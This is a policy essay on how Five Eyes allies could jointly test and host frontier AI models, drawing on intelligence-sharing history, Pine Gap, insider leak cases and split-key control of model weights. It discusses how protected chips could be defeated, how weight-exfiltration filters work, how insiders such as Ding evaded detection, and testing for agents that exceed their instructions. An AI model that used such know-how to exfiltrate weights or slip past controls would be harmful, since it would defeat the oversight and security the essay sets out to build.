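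Those channels could matter most because AI safety institutes do much of their work in public, and a secure route would let them exchange findings that would help an attacker. But the statement doesn't specify which channels, and the governments have promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They have not announced a budget, a deadline or a division of tasks.

Australia can offer land, energy and minerals, such as the data centre sites and gallium that Merchant recommends. In June 2026 Australia and Britain signed a statement on securing critical minerals for defence, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026). The two countries had also recently signed a memorandum on AI safety and security that covers emerging risks and test methods.

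The same statement describes an example of shared military AI in use under AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. For the first time, an Australian patrol aircraft used AUKUS algorithms to process sounds from the three countries' underwater sensors more quickly. Australia contributed an aircraft in the right region, much as it had with its satellite stations. The three countries have also agreed to develop payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles, with the first due in 2027. However, these are specialised military systems, so they offer little evidence of whether the United States would share a frontier model. AUKUS also does not include Canada and New Zealand, the other two Five Eyes members.

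New Zealand has the fewest resources, but it has speakers of Pacific languages who could check whether a model's safeguards work in Samoan or Tongan as well as in English. Any of the four members other than the United States could also independently check American models. Other governments may find a Canadian government warning about a Californian company's product more persuasive than reassurance from the US government.

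### An allocation of five testing tasks

The allocation below gives each country one task to lead and a sample of another country's task to repeat.

| Task | Lead | Reason | Repeats a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Britain | AISI already measures this | Canada |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | United States | It can compare answers with its own weapons secrets | Britain |
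| Agents that exceed their instructions | Canada | Its AI research | New Zealand |
| Attacks on power, water and mining equipment | Australia | It has remote networks and mines on which to model the tests | United States |
| Safeguards in Pacific languages | New Zealand | Its speakers of those languages | Australia |

No two countries check each other's work, so no pair can trade lenient reviews. Suppose each task consists of 200 tests. If all five countries ran every test, each would run 1,000 on every new model. Under this allocation, each runs its own 200 and repeats 40 of another country's, for a total of 240.

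Checking a random sample of 40 results catches most careless work. If 10 of a lead country's 200 results were wrong, a sample of that size would include at least one of them about 90% of the time, compared with about 66% for a sample of 20. The checker should run each test several times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Suppose AISI reports that a model completed 30% of its hacking tests. Canada should then expect the model to complete about 12 of its own 40 tests, give or take about three. If the model completes 22, luck is an unlikely explanation. The two teams would compare full records of what the model did, and might find that the Canadians gave it more time or better tools. Until they know why the results differ, governments should plan on the higher figure, because underestimating the model is the greater danger.

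Repeating a test can't reveal that the test is badly designed. If AISI's list omitted an important kind of attack, Canada would omit it too. The checker should therefore write some tests of its own, perhaps 10 in addition to the 40, and keep them secret from the lead country until both have finished.

Specialisation saves a lot of effort and lets a small team become very good at one subject. But the other four countries may lose the ability to judge that subject for themselves, and they depend on the lead country's access to models. If a developer stopped giving AISI its models, all five countries would lose their main results on hacking, so Canada needs its own access, arranged in advance, and enough trained staff to take over.

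The partners could also borrow the founders' rule on raw traffic. A lead country would share its test questions, settings and complete records of the model's answers, along with the final score. Another member could then redo the analysis even if it could no longer run the model. Developers would want limits on who sees this material because of the risk of distillation.

New Zealand would struggle with an equal share of the work. It could run a shorter list of tests or lend staff to a larger partner. In 1954 a British officer advised that New Zealand's operators were more useful at Australian and British posts than at its own station, and by 1960 nine of the country's 42 signals staff worked overseas. Each member should also reserve some testing time for its own priorities, not just its partners'.

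### Whether testing can secure access

Testing is a weaker bargaining tool than listening posts were in one respect, because it depends on the access it is meant to earn. Australia could intercept Indonesian messages without asking NSA, but AISI needs a developer's cooperation, and in practice Washington's tolerance, to test a closed American model before release. AISI's skills did not prevent the interruption of September 2026, although they may have helped Britain argue for reversing it. Asked about future access, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

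Testing is also easier for the United States to replace than much of what the smaller Five Eyes members contributed, because it could hire more testers of its own but could not create another coastline near Indonesia. The best reply is that independence is harder to replace than skill. Customers and governments abroad may not trust American tests of American products, so a developer that wants to sell to them has a commercial reason to let AISI test its products.

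Testers can reduce their dependence by doing useful work that needs nobody's permission. AISI and its American counterpart could test Kimi K3 because it was an open model. An ally can test any open model in its own languages or against copies of its own infrastructure. The US government would want those results even during a dispute over closed models.

Good testing is probably enough to earn early access for testers and a say in common standards. It is unlikely to guarantee that an intelligence agency can keep using a model for its daily work, because that access is worth much more to the recipient and gives the owner less in return. To secure it, the four allies would do better to bargain together. Washington could replace British tests fairly quickly, but replacing Canadian electricity and Australian minerals as well would be slow and expensive. Britain already has AI security agreements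 with Canada and Australia, so the three could begin by agreeing on what to ask for together in return for their contributions.

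## Running joint sites and embedding staff

Since the 1960s, Australia has provided the land for Pine Gap, a ground station near Alice Springs that controls American listening satellites and processes what they collect. Washington cannot easily replace that land, and the two countries run the station together. Allies that wanted a shared computing site for a frontier model would face many of the same questions about who gives the orders and what each side may see.

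### The Pine Gap treaty

The treaty of 9 December 1966 provided for "a facility for general defence research in the space field", according to *An Agreement to extend the period of operation* (1999), a report by the Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties. Australia supplied the land and kept title to it, and the United States received rights of access, joint use and occupation. The research was a cover story for intelligence collection. Desmond Ball, the leading scholar of the base, told the committee that the base's satellites intercept missile test data, radar signals, communications with other satellites, and microwave traffic, including long-distance telephone calls.

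The working rules are in a separate classified agreement. Ball says it sets out the senior Australian's authority, how staff schedule the satellites, who receives the intelligence, and which visitors may enter each section.

Until 1988, either government could end the treaty on one year's notice. Prime Minister Hawke (1988), in *Parliamentary Statement by the Prime Minister on the Joint Defence Facilities*, called this unsatisfactory and announced a ten-year extension with three years' notice. A further amendment, signed in 1998, barred either government from giving notice for seven years, so the treaty could not end before November 2008. That amendment took effect only in August 2000, according to Nautilus Institute's *Bibliography*. The station kept running in the meantime because the older terms continued until either government gave notice.

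### Who works there and who decides

Ministers and critics describe the Pine Gap workforce differently mainly because they count different people. Richard Marles, the defence minister, told parliament that half the personnel are Australian and that Australia shares command and control with the United States (*Securing Australia's Sovereignty*, 2023). *Australia's participation in the Pine Gap enterprise* (Ball, Robinson and Tanter, 2016) reports that of about 420 Australians there in June 2008, some 320 worked for contractors, 50 were police officers guarding the site, and only about 50 worked in operations.

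Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap* (2026), a critical account by the journalist Peter Cronau, puts the total number of Australians and Americans in operations at 180. If that figure and the Australian count are both right, Australians make up about 28% of the operations staff, who do the intelligence work. That is close to the 30% Hawke forecast in 1988, but the Australian count is now 18 years old.

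The Chief of Facility has always been an American. Hawke created the post of deputy chief for an Australian, who shares responsibility for managing the station and is ultimately responsible for its physical security. Australians also serve as deputy chief of operations and chief of intelligence operations, and lead some of the teams on the operations floor.

It is less clear how much these posts let Australia decide. Ball told the 1999 committee that an Australian had since 1980 chaired the station's scheduling committee, which met every morning to choose where the antennas would listen for the next 24 hours. But Ball and colleagues later wrote that the "vast bulk" of the satellites' tasks come from the United States. Both can be true, since the chair may be scheduling requests that mostly come from Washington. Australia has real influence inside the station, but it does not control the satellites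 or networks that make the station useful.

### Full knowledge and concurrence

Australian governments say they host joint sites with "full knowledge and concurrence". Full knowledge means that Australia understands in detail any foreign capability or activity on its territory. Concurrence means that it approves the presence of that capability for agreed purposes, but not necessarily each task.

*Ministerial Statement* (2019), by Christopher Pyne, an earlier defence minister, gives the fullest account of what this requires in practice. Pyne said that the United States consults Australia about any new or significantly changed purpose and briefs it on results. It also gives notice of new equipment, including communications links, early enough for Australia to ask questions. Australia can withdraw its agreement. Marles similarly told an interviewer that the doctrine covers objectives and not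 "the specifics of any given task" (Australian Department of Defence, *Greg Jennett, ABC News24, Afternoon Briefing*, 2023).

The best-known failure came during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when, according to Cronau, the United States put Pine Gap on nuclear alert and Prime Minister Gough Whitlam found out only later. This broke the doctrine only if the doctrine already existed. In 2013 the defence minister, Stephen Smith, said that it did not exist before Hawke took office. *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* (2013), published in The Strategist, disputes this. Hawke said that only a handful of Australian officials did the central work at the station in the 1970s, so few people could have warned Canberra.

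Cronau also quotes a leaked NSA paper that calls the doctrine "Full Knowledge and *Compliance*", and infers that NSA expects Australia to obey. That inference seems weak, because the sentence he quotes bars anyone from operating the station for any purpose without Australia's "compliance". The NSA writer probably just chose the wrong word.

Ball and colleagues, who are not defenders of the base, conclude that there is no longer any doubt that Australia has full access to it, except for one American cryptographic room. They infer that a government that knows what a base does and agrees to it shares responsibility for the results.

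Very few people have had full knowledge of Pine Gap. In 1998 and 1999, Australia's defence minister refused to let the parliamentary treaties committee visit the site, although a US House committee had visited twice in 1997. The treaties committee instead received a briefing in Canberra, which it complained contained "less information than can be found in a public library". The committee supported extending the Pine Gap agreement in principle, but four members dissented and wanted the extension postponed.

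### Menwith Hill

Britain uses almost the same formula, "full knowledge and consent", for Menwith Hill in North Yorkshire, NSA's largest overseas surveillance base. The Intercept's *U.K. Government Pressured Over Secret Base’s Role in Trump’s Drone Strikes* (2017) reports 578 British and 627 American staff there, with an unknown number of GCHQ employees among the British. As at Pine Gap, the near-equal totals don't show who produces the intelligence.

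In 1998 the armed forces minister, John Reid, assured parliament that nothing at Menwith Hill could harm British interests because British staff were "integrated into every level" of the base (Hansard 1998). Norman Baker, an opposition MP, asked whether Britain had access to everything the base intercepted. Reid repeated that the staff were integrated and did not answer the question. Ball and colleagues report that Australian officials consider Pine Gap much more genuinely joint than Menwith Hill, though those officials are judging their own work.

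The British and American governments have given inconsistent accounts of who owns Menwith Hill. British ministers have long said that the site belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and in February 2026 one told parliament that the United States owns no military land or buildings in Britain, according to Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2026). But Declassified UK's *The 24-site US military network in Britain worth £11 billion* cites an American document that lists facilities at Menwith Hill as US-owned, with a replacement value of $850 million. The Americans may be counting buildings they paid for on British land.

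The more serious dispute is over what Britain has consented to. Leaked documents connect the base to American operations to capture or kill suspected terrorists, some of them outside declared war zones. If ministers knew about each operation, they share some responsibility for it. If they approved only the general purpose, they did not have the "full knowledge" claimed. In 2015 a British parliamentary committee warned that unclear policy on these killings could expose front-line staff to criminal liability.

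Britain can refuse consent. In early 2026 it turned down an American request to use its bases in the war with Iran, then on 1 March allowed limited "defensive" action from bases such as RAF Fairford and Diego Garcia, according to Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026). A host can see aircraft take off, but it is much harder to tell which intercept was used to help choose a target. It would be harder still to tell whether someone asked a model for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it.

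Members of the British parliament have had as much trouble as the Australian committee. The motion *Menwith Hill Station* (Madden, 1994) protested that the ministry denied most members access to the base. More recently, a private member's bill, the *United States Military and Security Operations (Oversight) Bill* (UK Parliament), sought to give parliament's intelligence committee oversight of American operations from British bases.

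### Liaison officers and embedded officers

Partners can also place staff inside each other's agencies. A liaison officer works from an office at the partner's headquarters but represents their own agency and takes orders from it. The officer sees what the partner chooses or has promised to show, and openly reports it back. The 1956 UKUSA text gave liaison officers fairly free access.

An embedded officer fills a job in the partner's organisation. A manager there sets the officer's daily work, while the officer's own country keeps authority over their conduct and career. In a 2005 newsletter published by The Intercept (2017), an NSA employee described this kind of arrangement at RAF Digby, a British base where American soldiers, sailors and airmen worked with British counterparts on "an amazing variety of targets".

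The detailed terms are mostly secret. When a member of parliament asked which agreements govern NSA personnel in Britain, the minister cited UKUSA and a network of bilateral arrangements, and said any details about the staff were classified (Parallel Parliament's *US National Security Agency* (2026)).

Embedded officers need a rule on what they may send home, because sending everything will soon lose the partner's trust and sending nothing makes them little use to their own agency. A workable rule would let them report on their own work, on anything the agreement already entitles their government to know, and on suspected breaches of law. They would need the partner's permission to send other documents. They should also be able to decline a task that their own law forbids, without having to argue with a foreign manager. The 2015 warning about criminal liability is a good reason to put that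 right in writing.

The main benefit of joint sites and embedded staff is that people can ask each other what a document means. Suppose a British test report says that a model refuses requests to write malicious software. An Australian official assumes the model itself does this and approves it for a classified network. An Australian embedded with the testers would know that a separate filter had blocked most of the requests, and that the classified version runs without the filter. The testers left this out of the report only because they hadn't thought to mention it.

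Little public evidence shows how often daily contact prevents such mistakes. The former NSA analyst David Rosenberg, who worked at Pine Gap for 18 years, describes close teamwork there, but most accounts come from people who liked the arrangement. Allies could still try it with AI using few resources, beginning with an exchange of a few testers. Britain and Canada have so far promised only to explore such exchanges.

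### The building and the machines

Suppose the United States and Australia want a joint site where they can run an American company's closed model on classified material from both countries.

The host should be the country whose secret data cannot leave, in this case Australia. The United States would keep the original weights at home, so it would still have the model if the site were lost. Australia would take on the risk of attack. Paul Dibb, a former official who oversaw Pine Gap, has called the base "by far China's most important and time-urgent nuclear target". A data centre would probably be a much lower-priority target than an early-warning station, but the host's government should discuss the risk with its parliament before building the centre.

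The two governments could avoid the confusion at Menwith Hill by listing the owner of every component. Australia might own the land, building, power supply and chips, while the developer owned the weights and licensed their use. The developer would prefer its own machines, or those of an American cloud company, because it could then control how technicians install and repair them. Even if Australia owned the machines, the developer could get much of that protection by having its engineers inspect each one before installation. If Australia owned the chips, it would still have a working data centre after a dispute, and the US government could not order an American operator to switch it off.

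### Two rules for the keys

The machines at the site would store the weights encrypted, and nobody could load the model without the decryption key. The states could split that key into shares so that no state holds all of it.

The method is simple for two states. A computer picks a random number, gives it to one state, and gives the other the key minus that number. Each share looks random by itself, but adding the two produces the key.

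When any three of five states are to have control, the computer hides the key in a curve. Take the key to be 7 and the curve to be y = 7 + 2x + x², where the 2 and the 1 in front of x² are random choices. The five states receive the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three states can recover the key. The first three, for example, would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two states learn nothing useful, because curves through their two points can meet the axis at any value. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock.)

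Splitting the key controls who can start the model, but a machine that has already loaded the model could run it for months. The site therefore needs approvals that expire, say after 24 hours. If too few states renew, the machines must erase the key. States can then stop the model by refusing to renew, which takes *n − k + 1* refusals if the model needs *k* approvals from *n* states.

| | Both of two states | Any three of five |
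|---|---|---|
| Who can start or renew | The two together | Any three |
| Who can halt it by refusing | Either one | Any three together |
| Can it run over an objection? | No | Yes, over one or two objections |
| Shares that can be lost before the model is unusable | None | Two |
| Expected stoppages, if each state fails to answer on 1% of days | About 7 days a year | About one day in 280 years |

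The last row assumes that the states' failures are independent, but a war or a shared software fault could make several fail at once. Still, the gap is large enough to matter to an agency that needs the model every day.

Requiring both states to agree protects the American owner well but leaves Australia with a model that Washington can stop within a day. Australia can stop it too, but as the main user it would mostly hurt itself. A three-of-five rule protects the users much better, because Britain, Canada and Australia could keep the model running over an American objection. For that reason, Washington and the developer would almost certainly reject it for their newest models. They might accept it for an older model, or for one that the five had paid for jointly.

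A compromise would require the American share plus any two of the other four to run the system. The United States could then halt it alone, and so could any three of its partners acting together. No single partner could halt it, which might worry one that had just discovered its secrets were leaking. The agreement could therefore let each state stop the system for 24 hours in an emergency, but require a second state's support to do so again that month.

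The host has a further power that no key rule can remove, because it can cut the electricity.

### What protected chips can guarantee

These rules work only if the machines enforce them. A host with the machines in its own building might try to copy the key or the weights while the model is running. Hardware-protected computing, often sold as "confidential computing", is meant to prevent this. The chip encrypts data in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. It can also send a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the chip and the software it is running. The states release their shares only if the attestation matches a version they have approved.

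If this works, the host's administrators cannot read the weights through ordinary software, a stolen drive is useless, and an owner abroad can tell if someone has replaced the program that erases expired keys. It does not guarantee that the model will keep running or that the approved software has no flaws, and it does nothing to stop a user from collecting the model's answers to train another model.

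Physical attack is the main weakness. A host government has years with a machine, where a thief may have minutes, and it has laboratories where it can probe the wiring or open the chip. If it extracted the secret that one chip uses to sign its statements, it could build a fake machine that passes the check and receives the key. The 2026 SL5 draft warns that commercial chipmakers do not yet design against such attacks. Protected chips make cheating slower, more expensive and easier to detect for a partner with physical access, but they cannot yet rule it out.

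The owner can add protection outside the chip. A filter on outgoing messages, like the one that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests, would hinder theft over the network even if someone broke the chip's defences. But it wouldn't stop the host from carrying a drive out of the building. Joint staffing is probably the best remedy for that. At Pine Gap, an Australian is responsible for security around a station led by an American. At the computing site, Australians could guard the perimeter, while the machine hall would open only to an American and an Australian together. Staff from both countries would check the seals on every shift and send a few randomly chosen machines for examination each year.

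### Approvals and logs

The Pine Gap doctrine is a sensible basis for deciding what needs both governments' approval. Neither government could use the model properly if the other had to approve every question. They should instead approve the purposes the model is used for, and require joint consent for acts that change the system or are hard to undo.

| Act | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Questions within an agreed purpose | The user's own agency |
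| A new purpose, such as planning cyber attacks | Both governments |
| New software, equipment or network links | Both governments, after a joint test |
| Fine-tuning the weights | Both governments and the developer |
| Letting an agent act outside the site | Both governments, for each type of task |
| Copying the weights out of the site | Both governments and the developer |

At Pine Gap the United States consults Australia, and Australian staff there can notice if it doesn't. A computing site can enforce more of this consultation directly. For example, its machines could install software only if an officer from each country has signed it digitally. The two-person rule for keys in the 2024 Five Eyes guide could require one person from each government. Signatures can't show whether a question about a software flaw serves an approved purpose, so embedded staff would still have to judge doubtful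 cases.

Each country will want to hide its questions from the other but see everything that might affect the model. The site could keep two sets of logs. The first set would record when the model started, who changed the system, how much data left the building and which outside connections an agent made. Both governments would receive a copy in real time, so neither could erase the record. The second set would hold the questions and answers, encrypted so that only the country that asked could read them. After an incident, that country would have to hand over the relevant part within 48 hours.

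A joint site can include a sealed area for each country if both know what each area is for. At Pine Gap, there is only one room that Australians cannot enter, and Australia probably has one of its own, since Ball and colleagues list "National Cryptographic Rooms" in the plural. The original agreement should also give the oversight committees of both parliaments equal rights to visit the site and read the shared logs, because Australian members who asked later were unsuccessful.

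### What still runs if one state leaves

If Australia ended the Pine Gap treaty, it would keep the land but lose access to the satellites. The computing site should leave it with more. If the United States stopped renewing its approval, the closed model would stop working within a day, but Australia would still have the chips and could run an open model on them. It could also keep using an older closed model if the United States had already given it both shares of that model's key.

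A three-year notice period suits the building, which takes years to plan and pay for, but may be of little use for a model. Open models are four to eight months behind, so three years is between four and nine times as long as they take to catch up. Washington could honour the full notice period by leaving the same model running until it was obsolete. The agreement should therefore require the owner to keep supplying new versions until the notice expires.

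If Australia left instead, the United States would withhold its share, and the encrypted files would be useless unless someone had copied the weights while they were running. Without that share, American questions stored at the site would also be unreadable.

If one of five states leaves, the other four should encrypt the weights again under a new key, so that the departing state's old share no longer works. If they still require three approvals, any two of them can now halt the system by refusing, so they may prefer to require only two. If the departing state hosts the site, it would keep the machines whatever the key rule. To keep running the system after a host leaves, the group would need a second site in another member's territory, with its own guards and inspections, set up before anyone threatens to leave.

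## Responding to leaks by insiders

A joint site needs staff who can open its doors and load its models, so locks and split keys protect it less against those staff than against outsiders. The Five Eyes partners have dealt with dishonest insiders since the 1940s, and their responses have varied widely. In the earliest serious case, the United States cut off intelligence sharing with Australia in 1948 and took about five years to restore it fully.

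### Australia loses access

In 1947 American codebreakers read messages that the Soviet embassy in Canberra had sent more than a year earlier. The messages contained classified British military estimates, so the Americans assumed that an Australian was passing secrets to the embassy. According to *Cold War I*, a declassified US Department of Defense history of NSA, the Americans alerted Britain, which sent Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, to see Ben Chifley, the Australian prime minister. Sillitoe had orders to hide that the evidence came from decrypted cables, so when Chifley demanded proof, he could offer only a weak story about a possible mole.

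Australian officials then checked their files, found none missing and saw nothing incriminating, according to Labour History Canberra's *Venona and the banning of the Communist Party of Australia*. Chifley remained sceptical, so Britain got American permission to tell him and two of his ministers about the decrypts, now known as VENONA.

The same chronology gives 20 May 1948 as the date the United States banned sending classified information to Australia. Washington already had more selective rules for what Australia could receive, which *Makin to Chifley* had reported to Canberra in 1947. An interdepartmental committee in Washington was to decide on Australian requests for top secret information unrelated to the occupation of Japan, and the rules excluded American research and development altogether. The United States could have tightened these limits for the department under suspicion,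 but it stopped sending Australia any classified information.

The ban therefore affected many people who had no connection with the leak. Sir Frederick Shedden, the head of Australia's defence department, told US Secretary of State Dean Acheson that the ban had disrupted the training of Australian scientists in Britain for a joint rocket range and was hampering defence planning in the Pacific (US Department of State, *Sir Frederick Shedden's Appointment with The Secretary*, 1949).

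The United States also threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Britain, according to a British file summarised by History Commons. Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, wrote to President Truman that British and American knowledge was so thoroughly mixed that Britain would have to withhold "the greater part of our own reports" to be sure of keeping American secrets from Australia. The file also records attempts to settle the crisis without telling the Australians how little Washington thought of their security.

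On 16 March 1949 Chifley ordered the creation of a security service modelled on MI5, which became the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO). The NSA history attributes the order to Sillitoe's visit, while a history hosted by FAS says Chifley asked Attlee for help. Five weeks after the order, Shedden described the new service to Acheson as evidence of reform. Acheson asked when it would be working, and Shedden could say only that its director, a judge named Geoffrey Reed, had started choosing staff, and that military intelligence and an older investigation service had already done much of the groundwork.

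The visit failed. In *Dedman to Shedden* (1949), the defence minister, John Dedman, called the news from Washington "disappointing" but not unexpected. Australia kept working on its security. By July the external affairs minister, H. V. Evatt, could report in *Evatt to Chifley* (1949) that investigators had checked everyone in his department who might handle secret defence documents and were now checking the rest.

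Chifley lost the election of December 1949 to the conservative Robert Menzies, and the American intelligence board then allowed a limited return to signals exchange. The NSA history attributes this mainly to the election, because Menzies could distance his government from the left. But ASIO had also had nine months to establish itself by then, so improved security may have mattered more than the history suggests.

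Sources date the end of the ban differently, probably because sharing resumed in stages. According to the National Security Archive, Australia regained access to classified information in 1949 and full signals cooperation in 1953. NSA's *Six Decades of Second Party Relations* says the ban on intelligence sharing lasted until 1952 and that the two countries exchanged liaison officers in 1954 and 1955. It also concludes that the rift harmed early US signals work against China.

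### Five later cases

The later insiders in the table acted alone. "Time before detection" is the time from the first known theft or disclosure until someone outside the scheme noticed. In several cases, this was well before an arrest.

| Case | Access | Motive | Time before detection | Who noticed | Official view of the damage | Partners' public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet sources in Australia | Diplomats who saw British military estimates | Left-wing sympathies | More than a year | American codebreakers | Secret at the time | The US cut off classified information |
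| Geoffrey Prime, Britain | GCHQ linguist working on Soviet messages | Sympathy with the Soviet system; personal unhappiness | 14 years, 1968 to 1982 | His wife | Incalculable, according to the trial judge | Sharing continued; the US wanted tighter vetting |
| Jeffrey Delisle, Canada | Naval intelligence officer with access to a Five Eyes network | A failed marriage; some money | About four years, 2007 to 2011 | Canadian border officers and the FBI | Severe and irreparable, according to CSIS | Reported threats to withhold intelligence |
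| Edward Snowden, United States | NSA contractor and systems administrator | To expose mass surveillance | About a year, 2012 to 2013 | The public, when he went to the press | The most damaging theft in US intelligence history, according to the Director of National Intelligence | No known penalty |
| Cameron Ortis, Canada | Head of a federal police intelligence unit | Unclear; he claimed to be on a secret mission | About three years, 2015 to 2018 | Investigators reading a criminal suspect's emails | Potentially devastating, in an early assessment of the material he held | No known penalty |
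| Jack Teixeira, United States | Computer specialist in an Air National Guard intelligence unit | To impress friends online | More than a year, 2022 to 2023 | Internet users and journalists | One of the most consequential breaches of the Espionage Act, according to prosecutors | No known penalty |

Prime offered his services to Soviet officers in Berlin while he was in the Royal Air Force, and then joined GCHQ. He passed security vetting more than once and resigned in 1977 without anyone suspecting him. In 1982, after police questioned him about sexual assaults on girls, he confessed to the assaults and the spying to his wife, and she told the police. Britain's Security Commission later recommended a trial of the polygraph, which American agencies already used, but GCHQ's unions opposed it. In January 1984 the government banned unions from the agency, citing earlier strikes and denying that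 Washington had asked for the ban.

Delisle walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and then sold it intelligence for about C$3,000 a month. He pasted text from the secure system into a note-taking program, saved it on a disk and carried it to an ordinary computer. Border officers became suspicious when he returned from a short trip to Brazil in 2011. Canadian media later reported that the country's security service, CSIS, was already watching him but did not pass its file to the police, who learned of the case from the FBI.

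Investigators discovered Ortis only because they were pursuing a seller of encrypted phones and found messages from someone offering the seller police secrets. Teixeira's leak was more avoidable. His superiors had warned him twice in 2022 about his interest in intelligence he did not need, and an Air Force inquiry found that some colleagues had deliberately withheld some of what they knew.

### Whether small members pay more

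The record suggests that smaller members have faced consequences for their leaks, while the United States has not. Australia lost its access, Canada reportedly faced threats, and Britain came under pressure to change how it vetted staff. No partner is known to have withheld anything from Washington over Snowden or Teixeira, although both also exposed other countries' secrets. A British official told a court in 2013 that files seized from the partner of a journalist who worked with Snowden included about 58,000 highly classified British documents.

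Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and the Ortis case does not fit it well. He was Canada's second serious leaker in eight years, yet the allies announced no penalty. They may also have secretly restricted sharing after his arrest or the American leaks.

Cases from around the time of the Australian ban are more informative. William Weisband, a Soviet agent, was working inside the US Army's codebreaking service in 1948, and the Americans did not suspend him until 1950. That year Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had given atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and in 1951 two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, defected. The British cases worsened an existing rift, according to the US Department of Defense history, but the signals partnership with Britain survived. The United States treated Canada less harshly than Australia, delaying their signals agreement after a Soviet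 defector, Igor Gouzenko, exposed spies there in 1945.

Dependence is probably part of the explanation. Britain got most of its high-value intelligence from NSA, so a British cut-off in 2013 would have hurt Britain. A cut-off also makes more sense while a leak could continue. In 1948 the suspects still worked for the Australian government, and Chifley doubted the accusation. Snowden, by contrast, had already fled when the partners learned what he had done, and the FBI arrested Teixeira within a week or so.

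If allies share frontier models, they will depend on the American developer as Five Eyes partners now depend on NSA. Britain could lose its next delivery of weights after a theft at a British site. If the theft were at the developer's headquarters, it could do just as much damage, but Britain would still want the next model. The agreement should therefore apply the same procedure to thefts at either place.

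### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as an engineer on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He used much the same method as Delisle, copying text into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

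Google was reasonably careful by ordinary commercial standards. It logged some data transfers, limited access to sensitive files, and compared where employees logged in with where they used their badges. Ding got around the last check by having someone at the office scan his badge while he was in China. Meanwhile, he was talking to one Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer, and he later founded another.

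Google noticed a new upload by Ding on 2 December 2023, and an investigator questioned him within a week. Ding said he wanted a record of his work. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the more than 500 files he had taken earlier. Google found those files only around 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The first upload had taken place 19 months earlier.

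The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the engineer downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. The indictment dates his resignation to 26 December. If both are right, he downloaded the material after swearing that he had no copies.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that he "never used" the files and never transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On 20 August the judge left the trade secret counts in place but threw out the espionage counts, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government,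 according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in that ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing on 1 September he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Perhaps he was distinguishing the theft from the alleged help to Beijing. The first description is more worrying for a company's security staff, because it means that even a feeble, disorganized theft went unnoticed for a year and a half.

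Ding received a prison term of one year less a day. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Teixeira got 15 years and Delisle got 20.

The crimes differ, and Ding stole documents about chips and data centres, not model weights. Still, allies should not count on long prison sentences to deter a company's staff. Prosecutors may be able to prove that an engineer copied a file but not which government he meant to help. If a model runs on a classified site, governments could apply their secrecy laws to the company's staff there. They have much less control over the many engineers who work on the same model at the developer's offices.

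### Years to detection, months of advantage

An equally capable open model usually appears four to eight months after a closed one. Ding and every insider in the table went undetected for longer than that. If a thief took a new model's weights on the day of its release and the owner found out 19 months later, open models would already have matched it for about a year. The thief would have benefited from the model's entire lead, and punishing the partner whose site had leaked the weights would not recover any of it.

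Snowden and Teixeira were detected fastest, but their cases are misleading because they put their material where others could see it, whereas an insider who gives model weights to a foreign state will try to hide it. Prime, Delisle, Ortis and Ding are better guides, and they took between 19 months and 14 years to detect. That range excludes insiders who were never caught.

An agency that discovers its reports were stolen can usually repair some of the damage, even years later. It can change a cipher, move a source or stop trusting information that an enemy may have planted. If a model's weights are stolen, the owner can do little beyond fixing weaknesses in later versions and warning agencies that still run the stolen one. However, the harm from a single theft of weights shrinks on its own as other models catch up.

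A leak does more lasting damage if the insider stays in the job. Prime could pass on new material for as long as he worked at GCHQ, and an engineer who took each new version of a model would give a hostile state continuing access to frontier AI. Methods and hardware designs may also stay useful for longer than weights. Ding's files included specifications for two versions of Google's own AI chips, and companies use such designs for years.

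Speed matters most before the stolen files reach anyone else. The FBI found the stolen files in Ding's accounts in January 2024, and nobody has publicly shown that he had passed them on. If a thief has yet to find a buyer, the owner has some time to respond. For model weights, a strict limit on outgoing data can add days. An alert that someone reads the same day would be more useful than any later inquiry.

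### A response procedure

The partners should agree on the steps before they share anything, because after a leak each will be tempted to protect itself first. The deadlines suggested here total about two months, so that a partner does not miss a whole generation of models while officials debate the response.

1. Notify. Whoever discovers the leak tells the developer and the affected governments within 48 hours, even if the discoverer is a company that would prefer to investigate quietly. The notice has to include evidence that the recipient can test. Sillitoe's orders to hide his source made Chifley doubt a true accusation and cost months. Each country should therefore name two or three people in advance who may see the most sensitive evidence, including at least one with the authority to act on it.

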